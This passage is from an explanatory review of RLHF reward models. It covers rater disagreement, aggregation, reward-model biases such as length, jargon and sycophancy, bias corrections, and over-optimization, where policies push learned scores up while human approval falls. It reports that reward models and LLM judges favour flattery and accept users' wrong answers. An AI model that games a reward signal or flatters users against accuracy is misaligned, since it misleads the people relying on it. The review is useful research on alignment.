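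When the crowdworkers gave one overall preference, they agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the margin above chance was roughly 60% larger for helpfulness and 40% larger for safety than for the overall preference. Researchers who checked a tenth of the work approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but less than 80% of the overall ones.

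Much of the disagreement on the overall question was therefore about how to trade helpfulness against safety. Asking about each separately keeps that disagreement from affecting judgments on which people mostly agree, but doesn't resolve it. Even when asked separately, raters differed on almost a third of the pairs.

### Opinions made up on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether raters' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. In their terms, measurement validity comes before aggregation. They distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of response:

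- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to say something.
- A constructed preference is one that a person puts together while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind.
- A measurement artifact comes from a faulty question or a misunderstanding of the task.

They tested for these using PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies, sometimes rating the same reply more than once. One rater scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the reply seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

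Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical reply differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They also report that every inconsistency about generic content was a non-attitude, but this is partly true by definition because they used the content to decide which inconsistencies were non-attitudes. The 44 cases can't show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings.

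In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

These inconsistencies affected the combined results. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

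This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who scores nearly every dangerous prompt close to 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. Filtering may therefore remove people with more permissive views along with unreliable ones. Removing raters at random would also flip some close votes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

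It is also unclear how far the findings apply to pairwise comparisons. The person who gave a greeting three different scores might still choose it over a rude reply every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better, but they worry more about questions of values, such as whether a political answer is neutral. Inattention does not fully explain the inconsistencies, which persisted among people who passed attention checks. Neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted who would be inconsistent.

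### Majorities and stakes

Even if every rater is careful and has a settled view, comparisons leave out how much each person stands to gain or lose. Suppose 55% of people gain 1 from getting A instead of B, and 45% lose 10. The average payoff of choosing A over B is

0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 10 = −3.95.

If 55% of people are better off with A, 45% are better off with B, and everyone picks what is better for them, the comparisons split 55 to 45 and the fitted score of A is higher by ln(55/45), or 0.20. The gap would be the same whether the minority lost 0.1 or 1,000. B is better for the group as a whole whenever each person in the minority loses more than about 1.22 times what each person in the majority gains, but that ratio can't be recovered from the comparisons.

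Comparisons would partly reflect the size of payoffs if people chose less reliably when the stakes were small. If each person's choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula, with these payoffs as scores, people who gain 1 would pick A only 73% of the time and people who lose 10 would almost never pick it. A would then win about 40% of comparisons, and B would correctly get the higher score. But this works only for small stakes. If the majority gained 3 instead of 1, they would pick A 95% of the time and A would win 52% of comparisons, despite an average payoff of −2.85. People who face a large loss already choose B almost every time, so making their loss even larger would barely change the results.

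### What pooled comparisons measure

Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on the pooled choices of people who want different things ranks outputs by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by adding up how often it beats each of the others.

This follows from the loss. If the data contain equally many comparisons of every pair, the loss is lowest when each output's predicted wins match its actual wins:

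Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b),

where both sums run over all the other outputs b, and p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b. The left side is larger for outputs with higher scores, so the output with the most wins must have the highest score.

With two outputs, the Borda count is a majority vote, but with more, the order of two outputs can depend on what else is in the data. Suppose the developer adds a third answer, C, to the example in which 55% of people gain 1 from A and 45% lose 10. The table shows the share of comparisons each answer wins.

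| What C is | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slightly worse version of B | 55% | 72.5% | 22.5% |
| A slightly worse version of A | 77.5% | 45% | 27.5% |

B comes first in the top row and A in the bottom row, although nobody's payoffs from A and B have changed. Everyone prefers B to its inferior copy, so including that copy gives B extra wins. Including an inferior copy of A does the same for A. The ranking therefore depends on which option has been copied, so the top row gives the right answer only by luck.

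The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average payoff when people share the same underlying values and differ only by random errors that are equally large for every output. Of any two outputs, the one with the higher average payoff then wins more often against every rival. The rankings can differ when a minority has much more at stake than the majority, as patients with a rare allergy might in comparisons of medical advice.

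### Answers that divide raters

Most preference datasets have too few raters per item to show how a reward model handles divided opinion. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They then measured how well the scores of six leading reward models correlated with the average human rating.

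Over all 750 answers, the correlation was already low at 0.330, slightly below the 0.361 that the researchers got from the probabilities that ordinary language models assigned to each answer. The table shows the reward models' correlations on the answers that divided raters most, using three measures of disagreement.

| Measure of disagreement | 120 most disputed | 90 most disputed | 60 most disputed |
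|---|---|---|---|
| How evenly ratings spread over the scale (entropy) | 0.292 | 0.228 | 0.175 |
| Chance that two raters give different ratings | 0.331 | 0.284 | 0.129 |
| Share of raters who didn't give the most common rating | 0.363 | 0.377 | 0.322 |

On the first two measures, the correlation falls by about half or more as the answers become more disputed, but on the third it hardly changes. The samples are also small. A correlation based on 60 answers has a standard error of about 0.13, so even the drop from 0.330 to 0.129 could be partly due to chance.

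Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers, which is closer to how developers train reward models. The best of the six reward models, the small Tulu-3-8B-RM, had a correlation of 0.404 between its score gaps and people's preferences. This fell to 0.169 on the 325 most disputed pairs. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, the leading reward model on *RewardBench 2*, had a correlation of just 0.054 on the full set.

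The researchers conclude that reward models are less well calibrated where people disagree. That may be right, but calibration would drop somewhat with any judge. If half the raters give an answer 1 and half give it 5, its average is 3, and many other disputed answers will also average near 3. This leaves little real variation for a score to predict, and random error in the 25 ratings hides much of it.

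A reward model can give two answers very different scores even when people value them equally on average. Training then pushes the policy toward the higher-scoring one. This might help explain the paper's best-known finding, that language models from different companies give very similar answers to open-ended requests. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared it to a river and most of the rest to a weaver. However, Jiang and colleagues didn't test the cause, and shared training data could have the same effect.

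### Training on agreement or disagreement

Developers could respond by training only on pairs that raters agree about. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this with the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's 2020 project. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 comparisons: one with high agreement, one with low agreement, one with a deliberate mixture, and one selected at random.

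The model trained on the mixture was the most accurate on 1,267 new comparisons, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst. The researchers then compared each model's scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
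| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random selection | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

It makes sense that a reward model learns little from pairs on which raters disagree. In one pair, 22 raters split evenly between two summaries of a post about a road trip, so the model could have learned almost nothing from a single rater's choice. High-agreement pairs are more informative, but Gooding and Mansoor argue that they mostly contain obvious differences in quality. A model trained only on those pairs doesn't learn to judge subtler qualities, such as whether a summary includes the most important points.

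The details are less certain. The researchers report that the random selection and the mixture had nearly the same range of agreement, but the random selection's correlation with factual consistency was 0.69, against 0.35 for the mixture. That gap probably reflects which pairs happened to be in each set, and other differences in the table could too. The safest conclusion is that developers shouldn't train mainly on disputed pairs and gain little by removing all of them.

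Raters disagreed about the road trip summaries because the two were about equally good, and a score gap near zero represents that well. The same gap would be misleading if half of people loved an answer and half found it harmful.

### Predicting more than one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed having the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each output. In a simple version, the network predicts a mean and a standard deviation. Suppose output A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while output B has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores follow bell curves, A beats B about 57% of the time. But the worst-off tenth of people would value A at −1.8 or less, and B at 0.9 or less. A developer worried about harming a minority could therefore choose B, even though a single score would favor A.

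The network can infer the spread from results that look inconsistent. When C was a slightly worse version of B, A won 55% of comparisons against both, even though everyone preferred B to C. No single score per answer can reproduce this. The best Bradley-Terry fit puts B 0.53 points above A, which predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, but only 45% do. A wide spread for A fits much better. However, raters who guess whenever they see A would produce the same pattern, so a wide spread doesn't prove that people have different needs. The developer must also decide how much to care about the worst-off tenth, which the comparisons can't determine.

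Another option is to use a separate score for each criterion. Dai and colleagues trained one model on the helpfulness comparisons and another, a "cost" model, on the safety comparisons. Raters also labeled each answer safe or unsafe, which set the cost score's zero at the boundary between the two. Dai and colleagues then trained the policy to raise its helpfulness score minus λ times its cost. The weight λ increased when the policy's average cost was over a limit and decreased when it was under.

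After three rounds, harmful answers to the test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the policy much more helpful. New adversarial prompts in the later rounds probably account for some of these gains. In a more direct comparison, which used the answers from the first round, a policy trained on overall preferences also became more helpful, but its safety improved much less. Using separate scores required raters to rank each pair twice and check each answer against 14 categories of harm. It also meant that developers, rather than raters, decided how to trade helpfulness against safety, by setting a limit on the harm score.

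A reward model can also predict a different score for each person or group. This helps most when different people can receive different outputs. In the example with payoffs of 1 and −10, giving A to the people who want it and B to everyone else raises the average payoff to 0.55, compared with 0 if everyone gets B and −3.95 if everyone gets A. The developer can do this without knowing how large the gains and losses are.

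But if the model has a 10% chance of misjudging what each person wants, the average payoff falls to about 0.05. If the error rate is above roughly 11%, giving everyone B would be better. Learning individual preferences accurately also takes a lot of data. For example, it takes about 100 comparisons to estimate, to within ten percentage points, how often one person prefers shorter answers. Scores for groups need fewer comparisons per person, but they treat everyone in a group alike.

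Personal scores also require people to have stable preferences. The median rater in PluriHarms gave conflicting scores to 37% of the similar prompts they rated, and a model fitted to that person would learn some effects of wording as if they were preferences. If people disagree because they understand "helpful" differently, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend fixing the question instead of personalizing the model. And when everyone must accept the same output, such as a rule about which requests a chatbot refuses, a developer with perfect scores for every person would still have to decide how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

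## Features that reward models overvalue

A reward model can match people's choices nearly as often as other people do and still make mistakes that mostly favor one feature, such as length. For example, when Stiennon and colleagues tested reward models on summaries improved by small edits, the larger model did much worse than people only when the edit had shortened the summary.

| Effect of the edit | People prefer it | 6.7B model prefers it | 1.3B model prefers it |
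|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter summary | 76% | 63–66% | 64% |
| Longer summary | 89% | 89% | 87% |
| All edits | 84–86% | 83–84% | 79–81% |

Judging from the averages, only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary, so a gap of 10 to 14 points on those edits left the larger model only one or two points behind people overall. The ranges reflect differences between the paper's main text and its appendix.

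People also liked the longer edits more, which is reasonable if many of them added a missing fact. The model's mistake was to undervalue good cuts. In a cruder test, one "summary" was the post's title and the other was the same title repeated twice. The smaller model scored the single title higher 85% of the time, but the larger one only 58%.

### Changing one feature at a time

People's edits usually change several things at once, so they can't show exactly what the reward model responded to. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. GPT-4o answered a question, then rewrote its answer to exaggerate the feature, for example by making it longer and changing nothing else. It then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so that both answers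 had the traces that rewriting leaves.

They made 100 pairs for each of five features and asked three people to judge each pair. They also scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a popular collection of preference data. They report two measures:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with the exaggerated feature.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from that of most of the three people. Despite the name, it is a rate of disagreement and doesn't measure calibration.

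The table gives the skew for people and for the average reward model.

| Exaggerated feature | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Length: more words for the same content | 34% | 60% |
| Structure: a list instead of prose | about 90% | 90% |
| Jargon: technical terms for plain ones | 21% | 48% |
| Sycophancy: agreeing with the user's opinion | about 50% | slightly lower |
| Vagueness: many broad claims instead of a few specific ones | well below 61% | 61% |

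Miscalibration averaged 39% across the five features. It was about 15% for structure, about 41% for sycophancy, and above 50% for jargon and vagueness. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models therefore disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

Together, the two measures show how often only the model or only people preferred the exaggerated version. The model's skew minus people's skew equals the share of pairs in which only the model chose that version, minus the share in which only people did. For jargon this difference is about 27 points, so if the model and the majority disagreed on 50% of pairs, only the model preferred jargon in about 38% of all pairs and only people did in about 12%. For sycophancy the difference is close to zero, so the reward models didn't favor flattery more than people did overall, although they disagreed with people about when the flattering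 answer was better.

Some of the disagreement is noise in the human choices. Judging from the agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report, all three people chose the same answer in only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous 25% of the time, or less often if they could also declare a tie, as these people could. Even an excellent judge would therefore often disagree with the majority. The gap in skew for length is better evidence of bias, because noise alone wouldn't make people prefer the shorter version two-thirds of the time.

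The vagueness result has a different weakness. Its human judges were three of the researchers, who had already called a preference for vague answers to such questions a clear flaw. They judged the pairs themselves because the questions were about research on language technology and needed specialist knowledge. They were unanimous on about 57% of the pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three LLM judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, far more often than people or the reward models did. Replacing a reward model with a prompted LLM judge might therefore reduce another bias but increase the bias toward sycophancy.

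### Where the biases come from

Some of these preferences come from the raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data and found that people chose the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was a list. People in the controlled test also liked lists, so a reward model that favors them has learned a real human preference, whether or not lists serve readers well.

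Skew measures how often a reward model scores the list version higher, not by how much, so a skew of 90% in the models doesn't show that training exaggerated the 65.5% preference for lists in the data. A Bradley-Terry model that learned exactly the right strength for this preference would score the list higher by ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64, whenever two answers differed in nothing else. Its skew would be 100%, and a model with a stronger but equally consistent preference would have the same skew.

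Jargon is a better candidate for a bias that training created. In the Skywork data, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none, but in the controlled test they chose it only 21% of the time. The likely reason is that jargon in ordinary answers tends to come with expertise, and people were choosing the expertise. A reward model trained only on the choices can't easily separate the two, so it may reward technical language even in answers that lack expertise.

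Bharadwaj and colleagues describe this as models amplifying weak patterns in the data. Across the five features, the average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices on the controlled pairs and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. The signs differ, so the models' preferences are not just a stronger version of people's preferences in that test. The preference for length is especially hard to explain as amplification. Length had about the same correlation with people's choices in the training data as in the controlled pairs, where people usually chose the shorter version. Raters' choices in the training data don't seem to have favored length, so the models may have acquired the preference elsewhere.

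A reward model may overvalue some features because of the language model it was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) tested this by scoring every token (a word or piece of a word) in a reward model's vocabulary as a response to a prompt. It then used word lists from psychology to measure which values the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens expressed. Reward models built on Meta's Llama differed systematically from those built on Google's Gemma.

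The paper traced these differences to the base models. The gap between the log probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to the same word, used as a score, showed the same pattern of bias as the finished reward models. The researchers also trained reward models on different base models, keeping the source and amount of preference data the same, and the differences reappeared. This is the strongest evidence, since the raters' choices can't explain a difference between models that learned from the same choices. It is less clear how much these inherited values affect the scores of whole paragraphs, which contain much more for a reward model to respond to than a single word.

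### Length, confidence and agreement in newer models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now select their training data to avoid it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works by comparing a 2023 reward model built on the DeBERTa network with four newer ones, including the leader on *RewardBench 2* at the time.

The test for length bias used grade-school math problems, where an answer can be made much longer without becoming less correct. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct one, and a padded correct one, averaging about 184, 171, and 477 words. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not it is padded. The old model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one. Several of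 the newer models were less likely to choose a correct answer when it was padded, and sometimes preferred a short wrong one, apparently because the attempt to remove length bias had gone too far.

To test whether reward models overvalue confidence, Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. They argue that a good judge should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. All five models preferred the plain wrong answer to the hedged wrong one. When the correct answer contained the hedge and the wrong one didn't, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. This bias is harmful because a reader who can't check an answer depends on the hedge to know when to look further.

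To measure agreement with the user, the researchers first found questions for which each model scored the right answer above the alternatives. They then added the user's suggestion to each question.

| Reward model | Prefers the user's answer when it is wrong | Prefers the user's answer when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
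| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | over 99% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The first column should be 0%, because the model got these questions right without a suggestion. Even the best model went along with the user's wrong suggestion about a quarter of the time. This is consistent with the finding that reward models favor flattery no more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared models with people on matters of opinion, where agreeing with the user doesn't make an answer less accurate. Fein and colleagues checked models against the right answer, and people might have failed that test too.

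The table also gives some idea of how much the base model matters. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models went through the same training but started from different language models, and they differ by 7 points in the first column. The AllenAI model and Skywork-Llama-8B both started from Llama 3.1, and they differ by 27 points. Preference training seems to have mattered more than the base model here, but the comparison is rough because there are only three models and each faced a different set of questions.

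Fein and colleagues also report two biases not previously described in reward models. One is position bias. When an answer lists several options, the score depends partly on where the correct one appears, with differences of 2 to 28% between positions. The other is a bias toward or against the writing style of particular language models. They measured how likely each of ten language models was to produce a given text, relative to the other nine, and compared this with the text's score. The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model, which would account for 4–16% of the variation in how the reward model ranks texts.

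### Subtracting a feature from the score

A developer who knows about a bias can try to remove it without retraining the model. The score is a weighted sum, w·h, where h is the list of numbers that represents the answer inside the model. Fein and colleagues averaged h over answers with a feature, such as padding, and subtracted the average over answers without it. Scaled to length one, the result is a direction, p, that stands for the feature. They then replaced h with

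h − (p·h)p,

which removes whatever that direction was adding to or taking from the score.

The corrections reduced the biases for length and hedging, and for position in three of the five models. On *RewardBench 2*, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length and position corrections and didn't change after the hedging correction. The researchers count this as no meaningful loss, but they would have accepted a drop of up to 5 points, as large as the spread among the benchmark's top five models.

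The length correction also worked in both directions, lowering the correlation between score and length on *RewardBench 2* from 0.61 to 0.07 for the old DeBERTa model and raising it slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, for Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalized padding.

Fein and colleagues also tested confidence by adding "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and checking whether a model preferred the higher labels when it had the question right. Removing the confidence direction completely raised the correlation between the two from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, apparently because confident language had carried some information about correctness in the second model. Removing only half of the direction avoided this drop.

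The method failed on agreement with the user because it couldn't make the models less likely to accept a user's wrong answers without also making them less likely to accept right ones, or causing some other loss. If a model represents both kinds of agreement in much the same way, it has no separate direction for the harmful kind. Fein and colleagues also class style bias as too complex for this sort of correction.

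Retraining is the main alternative. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the models on the new pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but by only 3 for length, which could be chance. Disagreement rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, which the models hadn't favored more than people did before retraining. The answer with the feature always loses in the new pairs, so the models learn to penalize the feature even where people are indifferent to it or like it.

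### Votes for the shorter answer

The corrections so far rely mostly on synthetic answers. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, looked for the same problem in real votes from Chatbot Arena. They selected 1,000 pairs in which the voter preferred the shorter answer, and the other answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting, such as headings and bold text. Five reward models picked the voter's choice only 32.8% of the time on average, ranging from 20.3% to 50.7%.

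This is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because the set leaves out every vote for the longer answer. In the earlier Arena votes that Frick and colleagues collected, the longer answer won about 60% of the time. Suppose every pair split voters 60 to 40 in favor of the longer answer. The best possible model would always choose the longer answer, so it would score 0% on a set containing only the votes for the shorter one, while a rule that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%.

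Liu and colleagues' correction raised the average to 50.8%. It changes the weights w instead of the representation h, but for a given direction and strength, both methods subtract the same amount from the score. The methods differ in how the direction and strength are chosen. Liu and colleagues prepared corrections for seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. They made each correction as strong as they could without lowering accuracy on ordinary comparisons by more than a fixed amount. For each new dataset, the method then selects the corrections that matter most, using only the answers and their scores.

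Choosing one correction separately for each dataset added 15.7 points on the Arena pairs, and combining several added 18.0, compared with 5.0 for always correcting sycophancy. Still, a coin flip would also score 50% on these pairs, so the result shows that the models came to depend less on length and formatting, and gives little reason to think they judged the answers better. Accuracy also rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on part of another benchmark, RM-Bench, but the better answer always had the plainer style there too. A fairer test would include an equal number of pairs in which the longer answer was better.

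### When one bias replaces another

Even a correction that passes its own test can cause other problems, because the features that reward models overvalue tend to occur together. Hedging makes an answer longer, for example, so a penalty on length also penalizes hedging. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects a policy by training a small Llama model to raise its score from Skywork-Llama-8B, minus λ points for every 100 tokens in the answer, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8.

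At λ = 8, a ten-token hedge lowers an answer's reward by 0.8 points. In a Bradley-Terry model, a gap of that size means people choose the higher-scoring answer 69% of the time. The reward model already gave hedged answers lower scores, so this deduction strengthened the policy's existing incentive to drop hedges.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an answer | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
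| Average confidence the policy states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer comes with more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice exam would have concluded that the correction worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, which shows that the penalty caused the damage. How it did so is unclear, since having less room to work out an answer could lower accuracy even without overconfidence. The experiment also used only one small policy and one reward model.

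Sycophancy didn't change significantly in this experiment, but it could in others. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts. Other users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore encourage a policy to side with the user.

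Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out this kind of substitution, even if the tester knows the true value of every answer. Their proof constructs four policies that differ only in what they tend to write before training. The reward model, the correction and the test results are the same for all four. After training, one policy improves without picking up a new bias, another improves but picks up a new bias, a third picks up a new bias and gets no better or worse overall, and the fourth gets worse. The fixed test cannot detect these differences because it does not include the answers that policies learn to write when trained on the corrected score.

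Measuring length bias by correlating score with length across all prompts can be misleading, because scores for different prompts aren't comparable. One published correction for length estimates how the score rises with length across a whole dataset and subtracts the trend. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average correlation across all prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models now favored shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias toward longer answers.

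Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction by using the corrected score to select answers or train a policy, starting from at least two different policies, and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the evidence needed to rule out substitution of one bias for another. Twelve reported better results from a policy but didn't track enough other features to show whether a new bias had appeared. Later work by Liu and colleagues comes closer to providing this evidence. They trained two policies on a corrected reward model and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the answers for quality, verbosity and sycophancy, but not confidence. Both policies became less wordy and less sycophantic than with the original reward model, and quality held steady or improved.

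## What happens when the score is used to choose

Pairwise accuracy measures how well a reward model judges pairs of answers that someone else selected. Developers use the model's score to select answers themselves, either by generating many and keeping the one that scores highest or by training a policy until it routinely writes high-scoring answers. Both methods also select answers that the model overrates, and pairwise accuracy doesn't show how many.

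### Keeping the best of sixteen

This happens even if the errors are random noise. Suppose the true quality of answers to a prompt follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. This reward model scores the better of two random answers higher 75% of the time.

A developer now generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 16 draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.77. Scores have a variance of 2, so the winning score averages 1.77 × √2, or 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to that variance, so on average half of the winning score is error and the winner's true quality is only 1.25. With a perfect judge, the winner's quality would average 1.77.

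Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality and error are independent bell curves with mean 0, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

This shortfall is called "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Under these assumptions the problem is mild. A developer who keeps the best-scoring of 1,000 answers gets one with a score of 4.58 but a quality of 2.29, which is disappointing but still much better than choosing from 16 would give.

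### Rare answers with large errors

More selection can do harm if the errors have heavier tails, so that extreme errors are more common than on a bell curve. For example, the same reward model might make a serious mistake on one answer in 1,000, scoring it 10 although its quality is −2.

| Answers to choose from | Chance of at least one such answer | Quality without the rare mistakes | Quality with them |
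|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | −0.42 |

The highest-scoring of 100 answers is still good on average, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 is worse on average than one picked at random. On random pairs, the rare mistakes lower accuracy only from 75% to 74.9%, a difference that a benchmark with a few thousand pairs couldn't detect. The damage also depends on how bad the overrated answers are. If they were of average quality, the highest-scoring of 1,000 would have an average quality of about 0.84.

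Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a reward model's error as its average distance from the true reward over the data distribution, divided by the range of true rewards. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one, divided by the gap between the best and worst policies. An error of ε, however small, does not guarantee low regret if some bad policy produces only outputs that together make up less than ε of the data distribution.

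For example, a reward model could score everything correctly except those outputs, which it gives the highest possible reward. Its average error would be below ε, but the bad policy would be optimal according to its scores.

Fluri and colleagues also prove that a low enough error guarantees low regret if the data distribution gives every possible output some probability. But the required error shrinks with the probability of the rarest outputs, and a chatbot can write so many different answers that the requirement can't be met in practice. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point doesn't remove the problem in general. These worst-case results show that a reward model can have a low error and still produce a bad policy, but not how often training leads to one.

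### Scores that rose while approval fell

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's summarization project. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model, varying how strongly they optimized, and asked raters to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization made the summaries better. With heavier optimization, approval fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences, so a developer would have done better to choose the summaries it scored lower.

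The experiment covered one task and an early reward model, but people judged the summaries, which is rare in this literature. When the researchers used ROUGE, an older word-matching measure, to pick the best of many summaries, approval peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models.

Selection can go wrong with far fewer than 1,000 candidates. Frick and colleagues had reward models choose among up to 32 programs written for the same coding problem. With many of the models, adding candidates eventually made the chosen program less likely to pass its tests, an effect known as over-optimization.

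Bai and colleagues tested for over-optimization without collecting new human choices for every policy. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained policies to raise the score from one of the two models. Both models gave the policies similar average scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher average scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

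The gap between the two scores reveals errors specific to one half of the data. But both halves came from the same crowdworkers, so a bias in all their choices would raise both scores without creating a gap. The test can therefore show that a policy has gone too far, but can't rule it out.

### How far a score can be pushed

Tracing the whole rise and fall takes many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and graded the results with the gold one.

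"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" measures optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the policy's output probabilities haven't changed and grows as they move away from the original ones. For best-of-n, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Plotted against the square root of this divergence, the gold score follows one of two curves, depending on the method, and each curve's peak can be calculated from its formula.

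| Method | Gain in gold score | Distance at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | α/(2β) | Twice the peak distance |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β ln d) | e^(α/β − 1) | About 2.7 times the peak distance |

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means an earlier decline. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n would peak at a distance of 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. A developer would have to choose among about 200 billion to lose the whole gain. Best-of-n can therefore go past the peak, but the cost of generating answers usually stops developers well before they lose the whole gain.

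Reinforcement learning has no such limit. It also moves a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against comparing the methods by divergence. One of the over-optimized policies in the summarization project reached a divergence of 250, which best-of-n would need about 10^109 samples to match.

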